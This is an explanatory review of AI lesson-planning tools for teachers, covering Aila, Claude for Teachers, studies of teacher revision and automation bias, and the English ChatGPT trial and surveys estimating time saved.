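Aila comes from Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of free teaching materials. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, the teacher picks a year group, subject and topic, and Aila suggests activities and an objective based on England's National Curriculum. The teacher then refines the plan, with Aila or alone. Oak National Academy says that Aila draws on thousands of quality-assured resources "wherever possible", and that this makes its plans more accurate than those from generic AI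 tools and gives teachers more confidence in them.

Unlike the American products, Aila has been through a randomised trial. *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?* (Hills and Henkel, 2026) reports that the trial involved 464 primary teachers in 108 schools. For ten weeks in autumn 2025, only one of the two groups could use Aila. The trial mainly measured planning time, but independent teachers also assessed the resources and found those from the Aila group no worse than the other group's.

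This result does not show that grounding improves lessons. Both groups could use other AI tools, so the trial compared access to Aila with whatever teachers would otherwise have done, which probably included using ChatGPT for some of them. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that teachers used Aila for only around 7% of lessons in an average week. Unless the assessors chose lessons planned with Aila, most of the resources they compared would have been made without it.

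Teachers didn't use Aila much. Its main function is to plan a whole lesson from scratch, which they didn't often need. Many preferred other AI tools, and fewer than one in five felt that Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. Others liked that it matched the curriculum and found it particularly useful for unfamiliar topics.

A bank of existing lessons also raises the question of who owns the material. *Row over claim Oak used copyrighted content to build AI tool* (Kenney, 2026) reports a claim that Oak used copyrighted materials without permission to build its AI tool, after publishers had provided them during the pandemic. Oak responds that the Publishers Association hasn't identified any specific materials whose copyright Oak infringed.

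### The case against Claude for Teachers

Dylan Kane, a middle school maths teacher in Colorado, told Langreo that knowing the standards matters much less than knowing how they build on last year's work and how to break them into manageable pieces. He thinks chatbots are already fairly good at this with a careful prompt, but mediocre when a teacher asks for a generic lesson on a standard. The Knowledge Graph addresses his objection well for maths, because it contains both the smaller skills and the order of the standards, but not for science and history, where it lists neither.

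Kane, who had not tried Claude for Teachers, also worries that AI tools will stop newer teachers from developing their own skills. The Education Endowment Foundation found that Aila helped new or less confident teachers most, so this risk may be greatest for the same teachers who benefit most.

Benjamin Riley, who runs the think tank Cognitive Resonance, tried the product and, in *Why is Claude for Teachers?*, called it little more than a teacher-facing "skin" on ordinary Claude, with one ready-made prompt for planning a lesson. The National Education Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Colorado, republished his commentary with a note that the views are not necessarily its own. Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, told Langreo that the product offers evidence-based curricula, learning progressions and instructions that teachers had validated. Much of this works in the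 background, so the landing page is a poor guide to what the product adds. But Riley also tried the planning prompt and thought the result looked no different from what OpenAI and Google offer. His test was small and informal, and the makers haven't published a better one.

Riley sees no value for teachers in a network linking all 50 states' standards, because each teacher needs only her own state's. A teacher who asks about Utah can get Utah's standard, though, which weakens this objection. He also finds the network politically reckless, given the right-wing backlash against the Common Core, and says it could amount to introducing national standards indirectly. That concern has some basis in maths, where the order of topics comes from the Common Core even for states with their own standards.

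The most concrete objections concerned privacy, and they led to changes. Anthropic's original announcement suggested that teachers upload student rosters, test data and attendance. Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's schools, objected that this bypassed the district officials who are supposed to approve such tools. Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center told Langreo that the federal student privacy law, FERPA, applies to school districts, so a company can't declare itself compliant. She also said that teachers can very rarely consent on their own to sharing student data. Riley added that Anthropic's training course makes individual teachers responsible for removing names and other identifying details.

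Bent replied that teachers should always follow district policy and that a version for districts was coming. That version arrived on August 28, and with it the school or district holds the privacy agreement and manages the accounts. The same day, Anthropic changed the examples in its announcement to data that doesn't identify students, and clarified that using identifiable information requires authorisation from the school or district. Anthropic also says it never trains its models on these teachers' conversations. Teachers can still sign up on their own, but they are then still responsible for removing students' names.

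Riley's test lesson was on the Civil Rights Movement. According to Cognitive Resonance, Claude produced a bland structure that would go wrong for all but the most expert teachers. He then asked for guidance on teaching it in a "red state", where many of his students' parents supported Trump. In its displayed reasoning, Claude kept "contemporary political issues" separate from the history. Riley took this to mean that teachers should not connect the past to the present, and saw it as an example of AI encoding and shaping social prejudices at scale.

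A chatbot can reasonably be somewhat cautious when a teacher has just described a politically sensitive classroom, but Riley is right that leaving out the present is also a choice. A lesson on the Voting Rights Act that stops in 1965 omits that the Supreme Court struck down part of it in 2013. The makers' answers about standards and curricula don't address this objection. Looking up the standards probably wouldn't either, because history standards rarely specify how close to the present a lesson should come.

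## How teachers review and rewrite what the chatbot drafts

The teacher is usually the last person who can change a lesson before students see it. At one extreme, teachers delegate the writing to the chatbot and use its draft with little or no revision. At the other, a teacher uses the chatbot to help her think. She asks which examples would expose a common mistake, rejects most of the suggestions and writes the lesson herself. Many teachers probably do both in one evening, and a list of ten spelling words needs little more than a glance.

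### How much teachers change

The best count of how often teachers revise AI drafts comes from feedback on student work, not lesson plans. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) studied a platform where a language model drafts a comment on a student's short answer and the teacher accepts, edits or replaces it. The 117 teachers, some in Brazilian high schools and some in higher education, left 1,050 of 1,349 drafts (78%) unchanged. About half never changed a draft, while the tenth who revised most often changed about two-thirds or more of theirs.

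Teachers may have read the drafts they left unchanged. The drafts averaged 43 words, and the teachers had already marked the answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the model wrote anything, so many drafts may have needed no changes. When teachers edited drafts, they mostly cut text, reducing the average length from 48 words to 41, and often replaced an explanation with a brief correction. Shorter comments are easier to read, but the explanation may be the part a student can learn from, so an edited draft isn't necessarily better.

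In a trial in Turkish schools, the median conversation with a GPT-4o-based tool contained just two prompts from the teacher. About two-thirds of the conversations were about producing materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. The Dutch educational psychologist Kirschner, who discusses the trial in *Efficient ≠ Good*, calls the pattern "Ask, Receive, Copy, Use". Two prompts leave little room for revision in the chatbot, but the logs would not record whether a teacher then rewrote the result in a word processor or copied it unread.

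On the Colleague AI platform, teachers averaged about four messages per conversation. This American figure is an average and the Turkish one is a median, so the two may be closer than they look. *AI-Powered K-12 Instruction* (Liu, 2026) describes the Colleague AI conversations as repeated cycles of ideas, specification, repair and formatting. Liu also studied clickable suggestions for what to ask next. Teachers clicked more often on suggestions that saved effort and produced something they could use immediately than on those that called for reflection.

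### Help with the plan or with a single task

American teachers often plan backwards. They start with what students must be able to do by the end of the year, usually a state standard, then choose activities and quizzes meant to get them there, then make the materials. A chatbot can help with choosing the activities or making the materials. A teacher who types "Make 10 multiple choice questions for chapter 7" has already decided on a quiz and wants help writing it, while one who asks "What manipulatives besides a number line can I use?" is still planning the activity.

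Both prompts come from *Backwards Planning with Generative AI*, by Keppler, Sinchaisri and Snyder, which followed 24 public school teachers, 19 of them in Michigan, through the 2023–24 school year. The teachers had taught for 2 to 27 years and had little or no experience with AI. In the autumn, each tried 12 set prompts in ChatGPT and then used it for 15 minutes on their own work while a researcher watched. The teachers wrote 201 prompts in those 15-minute sessions. They asked ChatGPT to make something in 55% of them, and asked for advice, explanations or help rethinking an approach in 15.5%.

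Seventeen of the teachers answered the final survey in May 2024. Five did not use AI for work, six used it but reported no gain in productivity, and six reported gains, such as doing the same tasks in less time. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (weekly), the two groups of users asked for finished materials about equally often (3.7 for those who reported gains and 3.5 for those who did not). But those who reported gains used AI to discuss and refine their plans much more often (3.2 compared with 1.7). Keppler and colleagues suggest that discussing plans with AI helps teachers choose better tasks, while asking for a worksheet can only speed up a task they have already chosen.

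That is an interesting idea, but six teachers in each group can't establish it. The teachers also judged their own productivity, and those who found ChatGPT helpful may have started asking it for more advice, not the other way round. At least four of the users without productivity gains still thought that AI had improved the quality of their work. (A later part of the paper lists different teachers as the ones who gained, so its analysis of how their prompts differed is hard to use.)

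In *The Teacher's Knapsack* (2024, last revised in February 2026), Keppler, Sinchaisri and Snyder add a mathematical model in which a teacher picks the set of tasks that takes the least time. Suppose she can practise fractions with her class through a hands-on activity that takes 20 minutes to set up or a worksheet that takes 30 minutes to write. She chooses the activity. A chatbot then cuts the time needed to write the worksheet to 5 minutes but doesn't shorten the activity's setup. She saves no time if she only asks for help with the activity, but if she reconsiders her choice, she can switch to the worksheet and save 15 minutes.

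Replacing a hands-on activity with a chatbot-drafted worksheet is worthwhile only if students learn as much from the worksheet. A teacher who always picks whatever is now quickest to prepare will tend to use more documents and fewer hands-on activities, because chatbots produce documents.

### Rewriting maths problems around students' interests

Teachers who adapt an existing problem delegate less to the chatbot, because the curriculum already sets most of the mathematics. In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026), seven middle school teachers used GPT-4o to rewrite problems from a published curriculum around their students' interests. After two hours of training, the teachers wrote 143 problems for 521 seventh-graders. They usually wrote two versions of a problem, such as one about sports and one about food, and let students choose.

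The teachers sent 558 prompts, about four per problem, and spent about four minutes on each problem. Of these prompts, 415 came after the opening requests, and 105 of those named a specific reference, for example to replace one brand of crisps with another. Many others were about realism. One teacher pointed out that nobody can have half a coin. After ChatGPT changed a problem about a plane to one about a car, another teacher wanted the driver to obey the speed limit. A third asked for something seventh-graders would buy instead of curtain rods. Teachers also objected to a problem that tracked a person's weight. Checking only the arithmetic would probably have missed nearly all of these issues.

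The students rated the problems 2.5 out of 5 for interest. In their written answers, 243 implied that a problem was uninteresting and 163 implied that it was interesting. Students often wanted references more specific to them than a whole-class problem can offer. One liked a problem because they often used Spotify, while another lost interest because of Roblox. Nobody rated the original textbook problems for comparison, so 2.5 might still be an improvement.

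Ratings were slightly higher for problems that had taken three to five prompts than for those that had taken fewer or more. This could mean that revision helps only up to a point, but harder problems may also need more prompts and appeal less to students. Walkington and colleagues had hoped for four versions of every problem but soon found that unworkable, because even one extra version of a ten-problem assignment would take about 40 minutes. The teachers were probably slower than usual because two researchers were asking them to explain what they were doing.

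*Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026) suggests that teachers may not notice everything that matters. Teachers identified no mathematical errors in the final problems. They made useful changes, such as adjusting the numbers in 16 cases, and one asked for circles again after the AI had turned a problem about circles into a general one about proportion. Yet students complained in 18 comments that the mathematics was unclear. One couldn't tell whether something was positive or negative. A teacher who already knows what a problem is supposed to mean can easily miss a gap that confuses a student.

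### What teachers say they check

In interviews, teachers describe reviewing carefully. For *Relief or displacement?* (2025), Dangol, Bowers and colleagues interviewed 22 teachers in a large American district that had adopted MagicSchool but had no formal policy on AI in classrooms in spring 2025. The teachers were relieved to hand over routine work but worried about losing the parts of the job that needed them. A social studies teacher who described working 80-hour weeks compared AI to an assistant for the more bureaucratic tasks. A teacher of multilingual students asked, "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?"

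Many of the teachers would not use a draft without reading it first. One middle school teacher said it was "not okay" to ask for a lesson plan and teach it without going through it. Another teacher called AI's test questions a starting point and heavily edited the ones about graphs, which the tools had handled badly. A third reviewed everything so that it would still sound like her, and a literacy teacher said she fact-checked almost everything before posting it. An elementary teacher had less patience for long revisions and said she would "just move on" when she found herself editing the same prompt over and over.

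Many educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) limited the risk of false statements by using language models only for materials they could review before students saw them. *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (Mishra, 2025) discusses interviews by Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson with 57 secondary teachers in Sweden and Australia, all experienced with AI. These teachers checked, adjusted, rejected and rewrote the AI's output. Mishra says this work was needed because the AI handled context poorly, not because the prompts were bad.

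These accounts are hard to reconcile with the finding that teachers left 78% of feedback drafts unchanged. People are unlikely to tell an interviewer that they hand out worksheets they haven't read, and teachers who volunteer to talk about AI have probably thought about it more than most. Nearly two-thirds of the teachers Dangol and colleagues interviewed also had over a decade of experience. But teachers may have read some of the unchanged drafts carefully and agreed with them.

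### Automation bias

A teacher who reads a draft may still miss its errors. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, even with enough information to see that it is wrong. Fluent writing probably makes this bias worse.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which ones were right, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The suggested score was always wrong, because the exercise had either four right answers, which deserved 8 points, or one, which deserved 2. The researchers told about half of the teachers, chosen at random, that the score came from an AI system, and told the rest that it came from a colleague.

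The answers were already marked, so anyone could have worked out the correct score. But when the suggested score was too harsh, teachers' own scores were still off by an average of 1.4 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points if it was labelled as AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested score was too generous, teachers' scores were off by 1.8 to 1.9 points, and the label made no clear difference.

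So the AI label had a fairly small effect compared with the errors that remained under either label. We can't tell from the experiment how much the suggestion contributed to those errors, because no group graded without one. The extra deference to harsh AI scores was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues think it arose because teachers saw the harsh AI grader as competent, but that fits poorly with their finding that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones.

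They also argue that experts who miss visible grading errors are even less likely to spot subtle flaws in AI-written teaching materials. This is plausible, but few parts of a lesson resemble a suggested score. The answer key comes closest because it gives the teacher an answer before she has worked one out herself.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught about half of the false positives, where the AI had found something that wasn't there, but only 40% of the false negatives, where it had missed something.

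Nobody seems to have measured what share of the errors in chatbot-drafted quizzes teachers catch. If a teacher caught 44% of them, the chance of a 20-question quiz containing an error would fall from 33% to about 20%, assuming a 2% error rate per question. She would probably catch considerably more in a maths quiz if she worked out every answer before looking at the key.

Warnings and practice may help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, an experiment unrelated to teaching, 93% of people warned about AI errors said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the others. These figures are self-reported, and people who noticed errors may not have corrected them. The trainee teachers in *Pre-service Teacher Perceptions of ChatGPT for Lesson Plan Generation* thought less of ChatGPT's plans after a guided analysis of them. They still intended to use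 it, but said its plans would need revision.

### What teachers learn by planning

Kirschner's objection to delegation would apply even if every draft were error-free. When a teacher chooses examples, anticipates misconceptions, orders explanations and decides where students will need support, she also works out how the topic fits together and what her students know. Kirschner considers this thinking a central part of teaching, not clerical preparation for it. A chatbot's plan may be as good as the one she would have written, but she misses the understanding she would have gained by writing her own.

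This matters most when a lesson departs from the plan. Suppose a fractions lesson opens with 1/5 + 2/5 = 3/5. Later, a student says that 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5, and points out that the class added the top numbers in the warm-up. A teacher who chose that warm-up herself may well have expected this mistake, and can reply that fifths are all the same size, while halves and thirds are not. If she took the warm-up from a chatbot, she may not notice the problem until the student speaks.

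Kirschner accepts chatbots for low-stakes administration, finding resources and suggesting possibilities that the teacher then judges, and as a sparring partner. His evidence of harm comes from the Turkish trial, in which students of lower-performing teachers did worse when their teachers had the tool. He suggests that weaker teachers let it replace their own thinking. The short conversations fit that explanation, but they don't show how well the teachers understood their lessons.

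Teachers have never planned everything themselves. They have taught from textbooks for generations, and they buy worksheets online and borrow slides from colleagues. In Keppler's sample, 42% of the teachers passed their plans and materials on to others. If using someone else's plan did serious damage, it should have been visible long before ChatGPT. Kirschner accepts the comparison between chatbots and these older sources, and he makes the same criticism of teachers' editions of textbooks and of colleagues who have already done all the groundwork. His position is consistent, but it makes his argument less specific to AI. It also underrates good textbooks, because a well-tested lesson from a book can easily be better than one a tired teacher would write late at night.

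A chatbot's worksheet is often new, so nobody has found its faults by teaching from it, whereas editors have usually checked a textbook and many classes have used it. A teacher in her second year with a textbook also remembers where last year's students got stuck. But she still has to choose the pages, explain them and respond when students go wrong. A chatbot can draft all of that, so she can delegate much more of the thinking. She can also ask it why it chose an example or what a confused student might say, which may get her to think about the lesson more than a textbook would.

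The risk is greatest for new teachers. Checking a draft requires pedagogical content knowledge, which teachers acquire partly by planning lessons. An experienced teacher who has a chatbot write a worksheet can still judge it against hundreds she has written or used. New teachers lack that experience, which is why Mishra asks whether they can keep up with the repair work that experienced teachers do. The more experienced teachers in Keppler's study were also more inclined to use ChatGPT as a planning partner.

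Still, a new teacher may well get a better lesson for tomorrow by delegating it to ChatGPT, since specialists preferred its plans to those of student teachers. No study seems to have followed new teachers for long enough to show whether delegating makes them worse planners five years later. As a precaution, she could write down the objective, two likely mistakes and one example before opening the chatbot. This takes a few minutes and makes her do some of the thinking that Kirschner worries about losing.

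### What schools tell teachers

Most American teachers get little help with this from their schools. In Gallup's survey of 2,069 teachers in February and March 2026, 18% had received formal guidance on AI, such as a written policy, 48% only informal guidance, such as a conversation, and 34% none. The 18% includes anyone with formal guidance on at least one of ten tasks. Malek Ash and Senseman report that fewer than one in ten teachers had it for any particular task, and that 58% had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback.

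Existing guidance rarely forbids AI use. Most teachers who had guidance on a given task said it neither encouraged nor discouraged AI. Guidance on lesson preparation was more positive. Among teachers who had guidance on each task, 58% said it encouraged AI use for adapting materials, 54% for making worksheets and 53% for preparing to teach. These results don't show whether the guidance explained how to check a draft, which is probably what a teacher with a doubtful answer key needs most.

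According to K-12 Dive, RAND found that the share of American school districts training teachers on AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 48% in 2024. In fall 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts provided this training, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts.

Official guidance tends to be clearer about who is responsible for a document than about how to check it for mistakes. England's Department for Education has told schools since 2023 that whoever produces a document remains professionally responsible for its quality and content, whatever tools they used. The US Department of Education's 2023 report on AI recommended keeping "humans in the loop". Common Sense Media is more specific, advising against using AI for special education and behaviour plans, while OpenAI tells teachers only to review the result.

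The teachers Dangol and colleagues interviewed wanted something more practical, such as a list of approved tools, example prompts for different purposes, training in ethics, and a single page on when AI is useful and when it isn't appropriate. One special education teacher summed up the district's message as "go explore it", which she thought was great for some people but not for those who needed more boundaries.

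### Reviewing one fractions lesson

Suppose the seventh-grade teacher asks for a short worksheet on adding fractions and gets these four problems, with the chatbot's answers in brackets:

1. 1/4 + 2/3 (11/12)
2. 3/8 + 1/6 (13/24)
3. 5/6 + 3/4 (1 5/12)
4. Maya eats 2/3 of a pizza and Leo eats 1/2 of the same pizza. How much do they eat altogether? (1 1/6)

The exit ticket is 2/5 + 1/4. The only advice on mistakes is that some students may find denominators difficult.

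She starts with the facts and the answer key. She covers the answers and works out the sums herself, because it is too easy to agree with an answer she has already seen. The key gives 1 5/12 for problem 3, but 10/12 + 9/12 is 19/12, or 1 7/12. A quick estimate would also have caught the mistake, since 3/4 + 3/4 is 1 1/2 and 5/6 is more than 3/4, so the answer must be more than 1 1/2. In problem 4, the sum is right but the story is impossible, because two people share one pizza and eat more than one.

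The chatbot's advice about denominators is no use to her in class, so she then writes down two mistakes she expects students to make and tries them on the problems. Students who add the tops and bottoms will get 3/7 for problem 1. Students who find the common denominator but forget to change the tops will get 3/12, which is 1/4 again, as if adding 2/3 had made no difference. A twelve-year-old can see that this is absurd, so she decides to do problem 1 on the board.

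The exit ticket works well. The right answer is 13/20, adding tops and bottoms gives 3/9, and forgetting to change the tops when converting to twentieths gives 3/20, so she can sort the tickets by type of mistake as she collects them.

The four problems require little thinking because they all use the same procedure. But the faulty pizza problem is worth keeping with a new question that has students judge a claim, which no other problem on the sheet does: "Leo says they shared one pizza. Without adding, explain whether this can be true." Leo ate half and Maya ate more than half, so the claim can't be true.

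Last, she checks whether the lesson suits her class. The draft begins by reminding students of the fraction strips they used last year, but half of her students never used any. She sets aside five minutes for the strips and drops problem 2 to make room. For the four students who are new to English, she adds a drawing of the pizza and the sentence starter "This can / can't be true because". A colleague with another seventh-grade class could reuse her corrected answer key but would have to repeat this last check for his own students.

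## How much time is saved and where it goes

Teachers have to check the lessons a chatbot helps them plan, which reduces the time they save. The best measurement of the net saving comes from an English trial, in which science teachers saved about 25 minutes a week on roughly five hours of lessons. American teachers who use AI every week estimate that they save nearly six hours a week. Yet more than half of the UK teachers who use AI say they work as many hours as before.

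### Net saving

The net saving on a task is the time it took before, minus the time the teacher now spends prompting, reviewing and correcting. Suppose a teacher needs 40 minutes to write a 20-question quiz. With a chatbot, she spends 4 minutes on prompts, 15 minutes working out the answers (45 seconds per question) and 5 minutes replacing two bad questions. That makes 24 minutes, so she saves 16. If she counts only the 4 minutes it took to get a draft, she may remember saving 36.

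The table adds three variations. All the minutes are assumed.

| Situation | Without a chatbot | Prompting | Reviewing | Correcting | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She checks a decent draft | 40 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 16 |
| The draft is poor | 40 | 9 | 15 | 16 | 0 |
| She only needed to update last year's quiz | 10 | 4 | 15 | 5 | −14 |
| She uses the draft unread | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

With a poor draft, the extra prompts and rewriting use up all the time the teacher saved. Even with a decent draft, she loses 14 minutes if she could have updated last year's quiz in 10. In the first situation, she saves no time if checking each question takes more than about a minute and a half.

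Teachers save the most time when they hand out a chatbot's quiz without reading it, so a large saving isn't always good. If the answer key is wrong, the class may spend five minutes arguing about a question, and nobody will count those minutes as planning time.

Learning to use a chatbot also takes time, mostly at the start. A teacher who saves 16 minutes per quiz recovers the time spent on a two-hour training course after seven or eight quizzes.

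Chatbots also save time only on work the teacher would otherwise have done. Fortune (2025) describes Sepúlveda, a teacher at a dual-language school in Dallas who has ChatGPT translate everything into Spanish. This probably saves time, because a dual-language class needs the Spanish version anyway. A teacher elsewhere who adds a Spanish worksheet only because it has become easy may help her students, but the worksheet adds to her planning time.

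### The English trial

The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran the trial for two charities, the Education Endowment Foundation and the Hg Foundation. It involved 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools and lasted ten weeks in the summer term of 2024. Roy and colleagues randomly assigned whole schools, 34 to each group. If they had assigned individual teachers, a teacher with ChatGPT could easily have passed a quiz to a colleague who was supposed to work without it.

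One group used ChatGPT to prepare science lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13), and the other avoided all generative AI. The researchers asked both groups to do no more preparation than usual. They defined preparation as choosing, developing and adapting materials for particular lessons, usually based on a plan the science department already had.

Roy and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, which was the free model when they designed the trial, so that no teacher would have to pay and none would have a better model than the others. OpenAI then gave free users limited access to GPT-4o, so some teachers may have used that too. The ChatGPT group also got an online guide by the consultancy Bain & Company, which covered tasks such as finding activity ideas, writing practice questions and adapting materials to a class. It included a warning to check the results.

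Each week, teachers recorded in an online diary how long they had spent preparing. Roy and colleagues expected ChatGPT to add to this time at first, so they treated the first five weeks as a learning period and based the main comparison on weeks six to ten. In those weeks, teachers in the ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, compared with 81.5 minutes in the other group, a difference of 25.3 minutes, or 31%.

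The time saved should already account for prompting and checking, since both are part of preparing a lesson and teachers should have recorded them in the diary. It doesn't account for the time teachers spent learning to use the chatbot in the first five weeks, but a teacher who took an hour to read the guide would have saved that much time in less than three weeks.

At the start of the trial, teachers said they spent about two hours a week preparing these lessons, according to NFER's *Teacher Choices Trial Summaries*. Those who used ChatGPT later recorded 56 minutes, so without a comparison group, the researchers might have concluded that it saved 64 minutes. But the teachers who avoided AI also recorded 38 minutes less than the initial two-hour estimate. Perhaps teachers had less to prepare in the summer term, or perhaps people overestimate when they describe a typical week from memory.

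### What lies behind the 25 minutes

Teachers typically used ChatGPT for about a third of their Year 7 and 8 lessons, usually for a single activity such as a quiz, and they used it less as the trial went on. The main reasons less frequent users gave NFER were that they already had resources and that the free model was too limited, for example because it couldn't make images.

The saving is surprisingly large for so little use. If lessons last an hour, teachers used ChatGPT for a third of their five weekly lessons, or fewer than two, and saved about 15 minutes on each. The comparison group spent only about 16 minutes preparing an average lesson, so ChatGPT would have had to remove almost all the preparation for those lessons. It is hard to believe that using it to make one quiz would save that much time.

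The most likely explanation is that teachers used ChatGPT for the lessons that needed the most work, while many of the others were nearly ready to teach. Some of the difference may also come from the diaries, because teachers knew which group they were in. Those with ChatGPT knew it was meant to save them time, so they may have rounded down the times they recorded a little. The saving is probably real, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figure of 31%.

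Poet and Aston report that teachers who were confident with technology saved more time than their colleagues, as did teachers who were less confident in their subject. The second group may have saved more because writing questions without the chatbot takes longer on an unfamiliar topic, as when a biologist has to teach electricity. Poet and Aston point out that these teachers also need longer to check a chatbot's questions. They could therefore have saved time by not checking them properly, and the time figures fit either explanation.

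The trial measured preparation time and the quality of some lesson materials, but not what students learned. The Education Endowment Foundation had originally asked for student attainment as the main outcome, but the researchers calculated that they would need 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. Even 156 schools would have been too few, because only about a third of the available science test covered topics that classes would study that term, so an effect of 0.2 SD on those topics would shrink to about 0.07 SD on the whole test.

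### Newer models and a later trial

Today's chatbots can produce the images and formatted documents that GPT-3.5 could not, so teachers could use them for more than a third of their lessons. Better drafts should also need less correction. In the quiz example, a model that needed only 2 minutes of prompting and made no mistakes would raise the net saving from 16 minutes to 23. The teacher would still need 15 minutes to check the quiz; without that check, the saving would be 38 minutes. As models improve, checking will take up a larger share of the time teachers still spend, and they will be more tempted to skip it.

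A newer model could also save less time than the trial suggests, because some teachers now already plan with AI. Very few teachers in the trial had been using AI to plan lessons, and the comparison group did not use it at all. A teacher who already drafts quizzes with a chatbot will save only the extra time that a better one saves.

The more recent trial of Aila had this problem, since its comparison group could use other AI. Even so, the Education Endowment Foundation reported that Aila reduced primary teachers' planning time by a quarter. That is close to the result for ChatGPT, though the tool, age group and range of subjects were different.

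It raises the same puzzle more strongly, because teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons. If those lessons normally took an average amount of planning, Aila could have saved at most 7% of planning time. For Aila to account for the whole reduction of a quarter, those lessons would normally have to take at least three and a half times as long to plan as the average lesson. Teachers may well have used Aila mainly for unfamiliar topics, but some of the reduction probably has another cause, such as changes in how they planned their other lessons or how they reported their time.

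### Gallup's 5.9 hours

The best-known American estimate is much higher. In Gallup's 2025 survey, which the Walton Family Foundation co-sponsored, teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week, while monthly users estimated 2.9.

Gallup asked teachers about each task for which they used AI at least monthly. Teachers who said AI changed how long a task took estimated the hours it saved or added per week, to the nearest half hour. Gallup removed the most extreme answers and added up the results for six tasks: making worksheets, making assessments, adapting materials, grading and feedback, analysing student data, and administration. It left out "preparing to teach" because including it would have counted some of the same work twice.

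Small errors can add up in this method. Suppose AI saves a teacher ten minutes a week on each of the six tasks. She has just said that it saves time, so she is unlikely to answer zero and may put half an hour for each task. Her total would then be three hours, when the true figure is one.

| | English trial | Gallup's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Science teachers whose schools were assigned to ChatGPT by chance | Teachers who chose to use AI at least weekly |
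| Work covered | Preparing Year 7 and 8 science lessons | Six tasks, including grading and administration, for all classes |
| How the saving was worked out | Researchers compared two groups' weekly diaries | Teachers estimated it themselves |
| Saving per week | 25 minutes | 5.9 hours |

Gallup's figure is 14 times the trial's, but the trial covered only about five hours of teaching a week. At the same rate, a teacher with 20 hours of similar lessons would save about an hour and 40 minutes a week, and Gallup's figure would be three or four times that. Time saved on grading and administration could explain some of the remaining difference.

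The estimates also depend on which teachers are counted. Teachers who find that a chatbot saves them no time tend to stop using it, so the remaining weekly users are those it suits best. The trial's average also includes teachers who barely opened ChatGPT. Diaries are self-reported too, but teachers can more easily record how long they spent on a lesson this week than estimate how long it would have taken without AI.

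In its headline, Gallup converts the 5.9 hours a week into "six weeks" a year. It multiplies 5.9 hours by 37.4 working weeks, which gives about 221 hours, and divides the total by a contracted week of 37.5 hours. But teachers work 50 hours a week on average, according to the same report, and 221 hours is only 4.4 50-hour weeks. Illingworth (2026) makes the same objection in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*, using the working week of English teachers.

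### Less work but the same hours

Saving time on a task doesn't necessarily shorten the working week. The English trial can't show whether it did, because the diaries covered only the preparation of certain lessons. The best evidence on total hours is a June 2026 YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers, reported in Bett's *AI use reaches 80% among teachers in the United Kingdom* (2026). Bett, an education technology trade show, conducted the survey with the computer maker Lenovo. Both benefit when schools buy technology, though the results on working hours would do little to help sell it.

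Among the teachers who used AI, 51% said it had reduced their workload, 40% said their workload was the same and 9% said it had grown. But only 35% said they worked fewer hours, while 55% worked the same hours and 4% worked more. So at least 16% of users reported a lighter workload but not shorter hours.

One reason may be that the savings are small. Kenney reports in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* that 20% of those who used AI daily or weekly saved one hour a week, 19% saved two, and only 7% saved more than five. In a 50-hour week, a long meeting or a difficult call with a parent can easily use up an hour or two.

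Duncan Verry, a director at Bett, said in Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* that "something else fills" the time saved. That is plausible, but Illingworth points out that the poll didn't cover where the saved time went or how many hours teachers had worked before they used AI. Some teachers may do the same work at a less frantic pace, which would also feel like a lighter workload.

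Contracts also affect where the saved time goes. In England and Wales, a headteacher can require a full-time teacher to be available for up to 1,265 hours a year, and Illingworth notes that this total doesn't fall when a worksheet takes less time. But over 39 school weeks that is only about 32 hours a week, so a teacher who works 50 hours does about 18 of them outside the rule. She can finish earlier on a Sunday evening if she saves half an hour then, but saving it in a free period at school doesn't let her go home early.

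Among users under 35, 41% said they worked fewer hours, compared with 26% of those over 55. Older teachers have usually built up more lessons that need only a quick update, and a chatbot saves little time on those.

The share of teachers reporting less work has grown since Bett's earlier polls. It was 34% in 2025, according to Government Technology's *Over 40 per cent of teachers feel like 'cheats' using AI*, and about a third in 2024, according to Tes' *Teachers ‘sceptical’ of AI benefits in schools*. The 2024 figure is for teachers whose schools used AI, not for teachers who used it themselves, so it is a poor baseline for a trend. The share reporting more work fell from 9% to 3%, then returned to 9%.

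American teachers sound more positive, but they answered a different question. In the Gallup survey that Brenan reported in October 2026, 64% of teachers who use AI said it gave them more time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. According to Utecht, 13% had "a lot more time" and 51% "somewhat more", while 29% noticed no effect and 7% said AI left them less time. A teacher who spends less of her week on paperwork can gain time for what matters most without working fewer hours.

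### Whether students get the time

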